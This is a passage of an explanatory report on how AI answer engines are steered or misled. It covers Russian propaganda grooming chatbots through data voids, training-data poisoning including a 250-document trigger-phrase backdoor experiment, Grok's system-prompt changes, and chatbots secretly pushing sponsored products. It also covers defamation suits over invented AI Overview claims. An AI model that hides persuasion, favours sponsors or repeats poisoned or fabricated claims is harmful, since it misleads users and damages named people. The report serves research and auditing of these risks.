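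This is useful evidence about which questions are risky, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that floods the web should succeed first where it has no competition, so both explanations predict similar patterns. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids without aiming at them.

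A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a subject. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russian state media reported that a January 2025 strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. No such instructor existed, so there could be no earlier, accurate pages about him. Anyone who searched for his name would find mainly the false story, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it. Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest worked in much the same way, but a state can publish its invention on many sites at once.

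Denmark's military denied the story when NewsGuard asked. A published denial can help fill such a void, but it may need to appear in several languages. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages than English.

### Other Russian sources

The Pravda network may have received more attention than its share of the problem deserves. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The test covered five subjects related to the war in Ukraine, in five European languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site linked to Russian intelligence. Only two links led to Pravda sites. This fits the results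 of Alyukov and colleagues, who got most of their Pravda links from Copilot, which Maristany de las Casas did not test, and none from ChatGPT or Gemini.

The wording of the question again made a large difference. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. In one malicious question, a supposed journalist asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

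These rates measure citations, not false claims. An answer about obstacles to peace could properly link to a Russian government page that sets out Russia's demands, if it said whose page it was. Citations are more worrying when the reader can't recognise the source. For example, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's copy of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, alongside reputable sources on the same subject.

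The British think tank Demos ran a larger audit in 2026, using 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights organisation sanctioned by the European Union and founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the source, and 16.6% endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. One OpenAI model cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat for its soldiers.

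OpenAI replied that it had retired its model, which had been available only to developers. The Gemini model was 2.5 Flash, which Alyukov and colleagues had tested more than a year earlier. The audit is therefore weak evidence about today's consumer products. NPR's July 2026 test is better evidence about those products. In it, chatbots challenged false foreign stories more reliably than ordinary search results did. The Demos analysis of the foundation's methods will probably stay relevant for longer. Miller, who led the research, writes in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced one another. An engine would therefore gain little protection from comparing those sites.

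Ranked links carried plenty of this material before most people used answer engines. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had trained coders label 2,183 pages that four search engines returned in January 2024 for queries about 20 Kremlin narratives. The coders judged that 18% of the pages supported the narrative, from 8% in Hindi to 36% in Russian. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test also produced a figure of 18%, but the match is a coincidence. Tonneau and colleagues classified pages by what they said, regardless of who owned them, and about half of their results came from queries that used the propagandists' framing. Some of the narratives were matters of opinion, such as the view that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt Europe.

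### From web archive to model

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval, because a link to a Pravda page suggests that the engine found the page when the user asked. Training-data poisoning happens earlier and leaves no link. For poisoning to work, a crawler has to save the propagandist's page, and a developer has to keep it after filtering out poor pages and duplicates. The page must then change the model enough to affect its answers, even when the engine retrieves better pages. People use "grooming" for both methods, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

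DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026, found clear evidence that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, had saved the pages. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. On an obscure subject, however, they could be most of what the archive contains.

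DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed these articles, because the model it used, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

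Propaganda can therefore get into a model, but a large presence in the archive doesn't guarantee it. DFRLab acknowledges that developers filter the archive and that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data exactly from its output. The test can also miss articles that a model learned from but can't recite, and a model that can recite an RT article won't necessarily endorse it when someone asks about laboratories. These results don't justify the confidence of DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" later models' answers.

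Chance also seems to affect how much propaganda reaches the answers. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese operation, but the ones DFRLab checked were empty because the sites loaded their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

### Blocking and filtering

DFRLab considers poisoned training data the harder problem. A company can block an engine from retrieving a site, but DFRLab argues that once a model has been trained on false material, the only fix is to retrain it, which is very expensive.

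Blocking is less effective than this suggests because the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and its claims also appear elsewhere. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found that hundreds of media webpages linked to the network's articles.

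Tonneau and colleagues tested a blocklist on their search results. It caught only 35% of the pages that supported a Kremlin narrative, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support one. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on news, government and other mainstream sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had hurt Europe instead. A search engine could hardly block the newspaper over one such commentary. GPT-5.4 read each page and caught 69% of the supporting pages, but about a quarter of the pages it flagged were false alarms.

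Training data is easier to protect than DFRLab's comparison implies, if the developer acts early. DFRLab recommends filtering archives before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a filter will miss copies on other sites. But developers replace their models often, so they can leave bad material out of the next one. Until then, an engine can still retrieve an accurate page that contradicts what the model learned.

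DFRLab cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to show how little material an attacker needs. In the experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. But those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted this, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine usually has to compete with many accurate reports.

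The risk is probably greatest with small developers who train on public archives and do little filtering. People who use their models without web search are especially exposed, because the model then has no retrieved pages with which to correct what it learned in training.

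## How the company that runs the engine can steer answers

The company that runs an answer engine can steer answers without planting pages or hiding instructions in them, because it writes the model's instructions, chooses its sources, decides which questions get an answer and sells the advertising. A company that only ranks links has some of the same power. Years before AI Overviews existed, researchers had tested how far a biased ranking could sway voters.

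### Biased rankings and votes

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments in 2015 in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. Participants said whom they would vote for before and after researching the candidates on a mock search engine. In four of the five experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but some people saw the pages favouring Gillard first, some saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a neutral order. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 election, with undecided voters and three candidates.

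Epstein and Robertson's main measure is "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in supporters of whichever candidate the ranking favoured. In the first experiment, the ranking that favoured Gillard raised her supporters from 8 to 22, and the one that favoured Abbott raised his from 23 to 24. Together, the favoured candidates' supporters rose from 31 to 46, or by 48.4%. The last column of the table gives the same net gain as a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking.

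| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Net gain as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, open bias | 102 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% |

A page favouring the other candidate, placed third or fourth in the list, disguised the bias. No participants in the third experiment showed awareness of it, and in India only 0.5% did.

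In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds up gains for rival candidates, although a real manipulator would help only one. The effect also depended heavily on the candidate. In the online experiment, Gillard gained 25% of the group whose ranking favoured her, while Abbott gained 13% of his. Gillard gained 6% even with the neutral ranking, so the pages themselves must have helped her.

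Epstein and Robertson also estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn:

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and a power of 25%, the formula gives a margin of 2%. The formula is easier to defend than Zweig suggests. In an even two-way race, each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice the share of people who switch. But the paper is wrong to describe the power as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, because that proportion is only about half as large.

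The Indian result deserves the most weight because those voters knew the candidates and were about to vote. Zweig calculates that the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of them, depending on the candidate. The paper also gives a figure of 19.8%, but this excludes the 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate, which was bound to increase the apparent effect. Epstein's often-quoted 80% applies to moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, who were one of so many subgroups that at least one would usually have an extreme result by chance.

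Each person used the mock engine once, for about five to ten minutes on average, and Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may not last. It could also grow over a campaign as people see more biased results. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* reports a later study in which repeated exposure to similar bias had additive effects. None of this shows that Google has biased its rankings. In an article for ProMarket, Epstein claims that Google has "likely been determining" the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper reports that nearly 25% are won by margins under 3%. If the claim is based on that figure, it counts every election that a biased ranking might have decided, whether or not the rankings were biased.

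### Biased single answers

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, repeated the test with written and spoken answers. An answer box that called one Australian candidate the better choice, shown above neutral search results, produced a vote manipulation power of 38.6%. When the results were already biased, adding a box with the same bias raised the power from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked 21% fewer results.

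In another experiment, 1,138 people questioned an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. One biased answer had a power of 43.8%, and six had a power of 65.8%. When one of the six favoured the other candidate, the power was 50.0%.

These are large effects, but the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, rating their familiarity at between 1 and 2.3 out of 10. Some heard that one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. For an American with no other information, that is a good reason to choose the first candidate. Others may have just followed the answer in the box, since their ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were didn't shift significantly. An answer about a famous politician would probably have far less influence, as the rankings did in India. The experiments also show only that one answer can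 have a similar effect to a biased list with much less text, not that it is more powerful.

### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change answers, because the company can edit it without retraining the model. The clearest public example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also replies to posts on the social network X.

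In February 2025, Grok's instructions stopped it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

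The changes in July were official, and according to Fortune (2025) they instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. According to Fortune, it was unclear whether Musk was personally behind the changes.

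The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under versions used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one question, on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The May instructions produced a reply that the question couldn't be answered without neutral statistics, while those of 6 July produced a reply that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

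This is strong evidence that the instructions mattered, because the answers changed when the reporters changed them. It also shows that the instructions are an imprecise way to control answers. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder, xAI apologised and said that an outdated instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The company temporarily took Grok offline and removed the instruction. It rewrote the prompt again on 11 July, then four days later restored a version that permitted politically incorrect answers.

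Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a change and test its effect, but it doesn't reveal everything that shapes an answer. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Further training could have caused this, and a published prompt wouldn't reveal that training.

### The choice of sources

A company can also change an answer by changing what the model reads. Grok's July instructions did this indirectly by telling it to distrust the media. A model can also search for particular views without being instructed to. The Decoder reports that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although its published prompt asked for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". It didn't look them up when asked about the best type of mango.

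xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that a user who asked "What do you think?" led the model to reason that it had no opinions of its own but belonged to xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then adjusted the prompt. The explanation is plausible, and it means that biased sourcing isn't proof of a biased order from the owner.

People noticed because Grok displayed its searches. Outsiders usually see only the citations. They can collect these for thousands of questions and check whether an engine starts to favour certain publishers, but they can't tell whether the cause is a new ranking formula, a licensing deal or a publisher that has blocked the engine's crawler.

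### Political questions without an answer

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, Google showed overviews for 7.5% of politics queries and 9.6% of law and government queries, compared with 13.7% of all queries. Google says it limits overviews on sensitive and fast-changing topics, but Xu and colleagues see signs that it makes editorial choices it does not disclose.

The gap alone is weak evidence of either caution or political favour. Travel and sport also had low rates, at 8.7% and 9.8%, and Google has no obvious reason to avoid those topics. Health, a sensitive subject, had a rate of 26.6%. Queries phrased as questions are also far more likely to get an overview, so the rate for politics would be low if people mostly typed politicians' names. An Australian study of more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025 found overviews on nearly half of political and news searches, according to ADM+S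 Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). The study used different queries in a different country and year, so it doesn't contradict the 7.5% figure, but it shows that Google has no general ban on political overviews.

Uneven treatment of rivals would be more troubling than a low rate for everyone. In the autumn of 2025, the Independent asked Google whether Trump was in cognitive decline and got a notice that no overview was available, while the same question about Joe Biden produced a summary. In AI Mode, the Trump question returned a list of ten links and the Biden question a written answer. Lubin reports in *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches* that Google said its systems decide automatically where an AI response will be useful and are "not always 100 percent consistent". The company added that it may show only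 links for current events, which would apply more to a sitting president than to a retired one. A second question about Trump produced the notice for The Verge but not for the Independent, so some of the difference may have been chance.

Outsiders can test this properly by sending the same questions about politicians from each party many times over several weeks. They would learn whether one side gets more summaries, but not why, because the notice doesn't show whether Google lacked good sources, had a technical fault or chose not to answer. Readers still get the ranked links, so a missing overview does less harm than a slanted one. But if Google summarises the doubts about only one of two rivals, it could favour the other even if its summaries are accurate.

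### The rules for advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to eight more countries by August. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adverts don't influence answers, carry a "Sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. The rules bar adverts near topics such as health or politics, and in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are under 18. Only adults on the free and cheapest plans see them. OpenAI matches adverts to the conversation, earlier chats and the user's past responses to adverts, but gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks.

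The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the company would "not accept money to influence the answer". *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs the auctions and serves the adverts. A separate advertising system makes it easier to keep payment from influencing answers, if OpenAI keeps it apart from the system that writes them.

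Google places adverts in and around AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Xu and colleagues found some above the overview. Advert labels can become less noticeable over time. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* notes that Google's adverts once had a coloured background, which faded to white, and calls the grey background of ChatGPT's adverts a weak way to set them apart.

### Sponsored products inside the reply

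*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on what would happen if a company broke the rule about answers. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used a search page, and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

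The last column of the table gives the average detection score. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
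| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The rate at which people picked sponsored books rose from 22.4% to 26.8%, which could be chance. People picked them much more often when the chatbot tried to persuade them. Labels barely helped, as the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Even when the chatbot was told to hide its purpose, people picked sponsored books about twice as often as they would have at random.

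The stakes were low because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others and nobody paid for them. People may resist more when a recommendation costs them money. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 instead of the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the promotion, only about 5% more of them took the money.

The experiment doesn't reflect ChatGPT's current adverts, which OpenAI says stay outside the answer. But it does show that this separation is OpenAI's most important rule, because a label is poor protection if the model's own words favour a sponsor. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which the company began testing in September 2026 and which let people talk to a business's agent after they click its advert. Users choose to click, but the conversation that follows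 may be much closer to the persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested than to a box beside an answer.

A model may favour a sponsor even when it hasn't been told to persuade users. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an earlier experiment in which the system prompt only hinted at sponsorship. Ten openly available models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table is easy and apparently very effective, but it only helps people who suspect that the model may be favouring a sponsor.

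### Checking the companies' promises

Outsiders can check the visible rules on advertising by recording whether adverts have labels, which topics they appear alongside and who sees them. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports a count of adverts in Google's AI answers and ChatGPT across five shopping categories. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees adverts on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans.

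The promise that money doesn't affect answers is much harder to check. Researchers could compare answers about a brand before and after it starts to advertise, or compare ChatGPT's free plan with a paid one that has no adverts. A sudden difference would be suspicious, though new web pages or a new model could also cause it. If the company favoured sponsors on every plan, the second comparison would show no difference. Salvi and colleagues note that a proper audit needs the system's objectives, constraints and logs, which only the company holds.

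Outsiders can partly test published instructions by running them through the developer version of a model, as the Times did with Grok, and comparing the answers with those the public gets. A persistent mismatch would suggest that something else is shaping the public answers. This test wouldn't reveal bias that training had put into both versions.

The companies also argue that they can't risk losing users' trust. OpenAI says that preserving trust is crucial because people use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks, and in March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from adverts, without publishing the numbers. Fear of losing trust probably deters crude interference, since users noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa almost at once and xAI reversed the change. It is a weaker deterrent against steering that people don't notice, because a company could steer answers this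 way and still see good trust scores. In the book experiment, fewer than one in four people whom the unlabelled chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, and people who used chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page.

Personalisation makes steering harder to audit. Epstein and Robertson warned in 2015 that a search company could show biased rankings only to undecided voters, while a regulator saw neutral ones. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have even more information to personalise answers with. Researchers could ask volunteers to share what they see on their own accounts, instead of testing with new ones, but they would need a great many volunteers to find bias aimed at a small group.

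## Who is liable for a false answer

Someone whom an answer engine has falsely called a criminal wants the statement removed, and perhaps compensation, but the law has long protected search companies from most legal claims of this kind.

### The protection for ranked links

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out the reasons for this protection in a 2018 case about ordinary search results. People can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and no company could check the legality of every page before listing it. A search company also has no contact with the authors, so it usually can't investigate what they wrote. The court therefore required search companies to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that was obvious at first glance. Whoever wrote the page remained responsible for it.

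In an earlier case, from 2013, the same court ruled on autocomplete, which suggests words as a person types. It held that the suggestions were the search company's own product, but that the company normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. An AI Overview makes complete statements about people and businesses rather than just suggesting words.

### The Munich case

On 20 January 2026, a user searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing house's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history as known for dubious practices. According to the overview, they trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money that customers had already paid and changed names to avoid being traced. It also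 included advice on resisting the demands. Six days later, another overview added a story about unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, found that the engine had mixed in information about unrelated companies. One of them had a name very similar to the shop's, which probably caused the mistake. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with these companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

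The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

In court, Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, as it does with ordinary results, and so had to act only on an obvious violation. It said it couldn't tell from the complaint whether the publishers had links to the other companies. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement. The engine had reworded the material and arranged it under its own headings, starting with a yes and ending with advice, and had added connections that appeared in none of the search results. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms that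 produced the text.

The court also found that the reasons for protecting ranked links didn't apply to overviews. Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors. People could still navigate the web with links alone, so overviews were convenient but not essential. Google told the court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

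Google also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary rests on other people's pages and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users could check the sources. But German courts already hold publishers liable for a false statement on a front page if readers can understand it without opening the paper, and the judges applied the same rule here. They found nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable, and Google's explanation of the feature was behind a three-dot menu. They added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Google promotes overviews as a way to save time, and few readers open the cited pages.

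If Google had won, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. The law firm had written about someone else, and no other linked page had made the false connection. Google would have had to act only if the violation was obvious, and a false connection between two companies isn't obvious to anyone who doesn't know them. The court refused to leave this gap. The gap is a persuasive reason to treat merged facts differently from a list of links, because the false statement didn't exist until the search engine wrote it.

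Google also argued that the text no longer appeared, so there was nothing left to forbid. The court replied that overviews vary and that the old claims could return. On 28 May 2026 it issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating eight claims about the shop's owner and seven about the subsidiary, as they appeared in the two overviews. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for the company's managers. The court refused Google's request to limit the order to Germany. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had not sought damages in these proceedings.

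The publishers lost on two points. The court allowed the statement that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it didn't damage their reputation much and they hadn't shown that it was false. The court also declined to ban a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found that neither overview contained it. But the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly that statement.

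Google announced that it would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. As of October 2026, no higher German court seems to have ruled on the question.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided in favour of the search company in a case about perfume. When people asked for cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, the overviews and AI Mode listed some and linked to the sellers. A company in the perfume group behind the brands sued over the use of its trade marks. The court held that European trade mark law applies only to someone who controls the use of the mark and uses it in their own commercial communication (LG Berlin II, 2026). It found that the search company did neither, because it only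 provided the technical means of presenting other people's content.

The two courts disagree about how much control a search company has over its answers. The Munich court held that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that the search company doesn't steer the text. Munich's view is more convincing because, as The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out, the company chooses the model, its settings, the structure of the answer and its place on the page. Grok's answers also changed when xAI rewrote the chatbot's instructions.

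The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The Berlin overviews seem to have summarised real web pages fairly accurately, and a reader would hardly think the search company was selling the perfume. The perfume company also told the court that its case didn't depend on whether anyone had ignored a complaint. An appeal court could uphold both results by ruling that a search company is responsible for a false connection its engine invents, but doesn't use a trade mark when its engine reports that a shop sells imitations.

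The Munich reasoning has since been extended to AI Mode. On 28 August 2026, a colleague told a professor of medicine about the answer that appeared when someone searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and then received a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The engine had apparently attached his name to the story of another former senior employee at the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to didn't name the professor.

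He wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court banned the three versions of the text that he had challenged (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The court expressly relied on the Munich ruling and on Google's knowledge of the error.

The Aachen judges also thought that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor test, because a model that changes its answer when someone objects could retract a true accusation as easily as a false one. Comparing the answer with the articles, as the Munich court suggested, would have been more reliable, since the doctor's name wasn't in them.

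### Defamation claims in the United States

American claimants face more obstacles. They generally have to prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. Private claimants usually have to show negligence, while public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. German law requires no fault for an injunction like the one in the Munich case, where Google had to show that the most damaging claims were true.

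| Case | Statement at issue | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | ChatGPT accused a radio host of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | Meta's chatbot placed an activist at the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Google's models linked the same activist to sexual assault, according to his complaint | Undecided |
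| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | An AI Overview told readers that the state's attorney general was suing a solar company | Undecided |

Courts may have ruled on the two open cases since then.

The Walters case began in 2023, when a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false account in which the radio host Mark Walters had stolen from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and didn't publish it. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. The journalist had received warnings about ChatGPT's limits and hadn't believed the story, so no reasonable reader in his position would have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice, and he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

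Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but a Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers. The facts of the two cases were very different. In Walters, the Georgia case, the false answer had one sceptical reader, who had used a chatbot that couldn't open the web page he gave it. Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results, under the name of a company that many people trust to find information.

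Wolf River Electric's case is harder to defend. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading the overview, and it is seeking more than $100 million. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, so the alleged error resembles the one in Munich. If Wolf River can prove the cancellations, it will have the evidence Walters lacked that people believed the false statement and that it caused a loss. It would still have to prove that Google was at fault, perhaps by showing that Google knew of the error and left it up.

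Robby Starbuck's two suits have done less to clarify the law. Meta settled the first and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. In the second, he alleges that Google's models invented accusations and supported them with links to nonexistent news articles. Google has described hallucinations as a known problem of all language models. That may help it answer a charge of deliberate falsehood, but a careful company would be expected to guard against a widely known defect.

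Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bears on all of these cases. It protects online services from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". Under the law, anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing information is its provider. The protection clearly covers ordinary search results, because someone else wrote the pages.

The case for extending Section 230 protection to overviews is that search engines have always edited what they show. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because a Google result put his name beside words about indecency with a child. The words came from a different court case listed on the same page, and Google's extract had joined the two with an ellipsis. A federal appeals court ruled for Google under Section 230. An overview that joins facts from two web pages is arguably a longer version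 of such an extract.

The comparison no longer holds when the engine adds a claim. Every word in the 2016 case came from the page, but no page contained the Munich sentence connecting the publishers with the other companies. Many American courts ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and inventing the false connection would seem to meet that test. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that content generated by AI might fall outside Section 230's protection, but the court decided that case without interpreting the law. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in the Walters case, so that judgment doesn't settle the question either.

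Under this approach, an engine might keep its protection if it accurately repeats a defamatory article, but would lose it if it misreads a truthful one. This follows the wording of the law quite well. But the injured person may not be able to tell which has happened, because an engine can fail to cite some of the pages it used.

### What each rule would change

Making companies liable for the text puts the cost of errors on the party best able to catch them. Google can compare an overview with its sources before anyone sees it. The professor in Aachen couldn't prevent the error, and he found out only because a colleague happened to search for him. Liability also gives a company a reason to hold back an answer when it may have mixed up two people.

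Liability may also lead companies to hold back true criticism. Suppose a warning about a dishonest trader would earn a company €50 in advertising. If there is a 2% chance that the warning is false, and a lawsuit would cost €20,000, the expected cost is €400. The company is better off showing nothing, even though the warning is 98% likely to be true. Readers might have saved far more than €400, but the company would receive none of that money.

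In the Munich case, Google submitted customer reviews that complained of poor service, name changes and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove these complaints. Google had no better evidence, so the court treated the overview's corresponding statements as false, though some may have been true of some customers. The court also gave the overview's opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and not from a person's convictions. A search company that follows this reasoning will be very cautious about summarising bad reviews.

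Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, warns that treating every answer as the company's own statement would encourage "overly restrictive content moderation". The concern is reasonable, but readers would lose less than it might seem, because the reviews would still be in the ranked links. The Munich order also made Google pay most of the legal expenses and threatens fines only if it repeats the claims, which gives it far less reason to suppress true statements than a claim for $100 million would.

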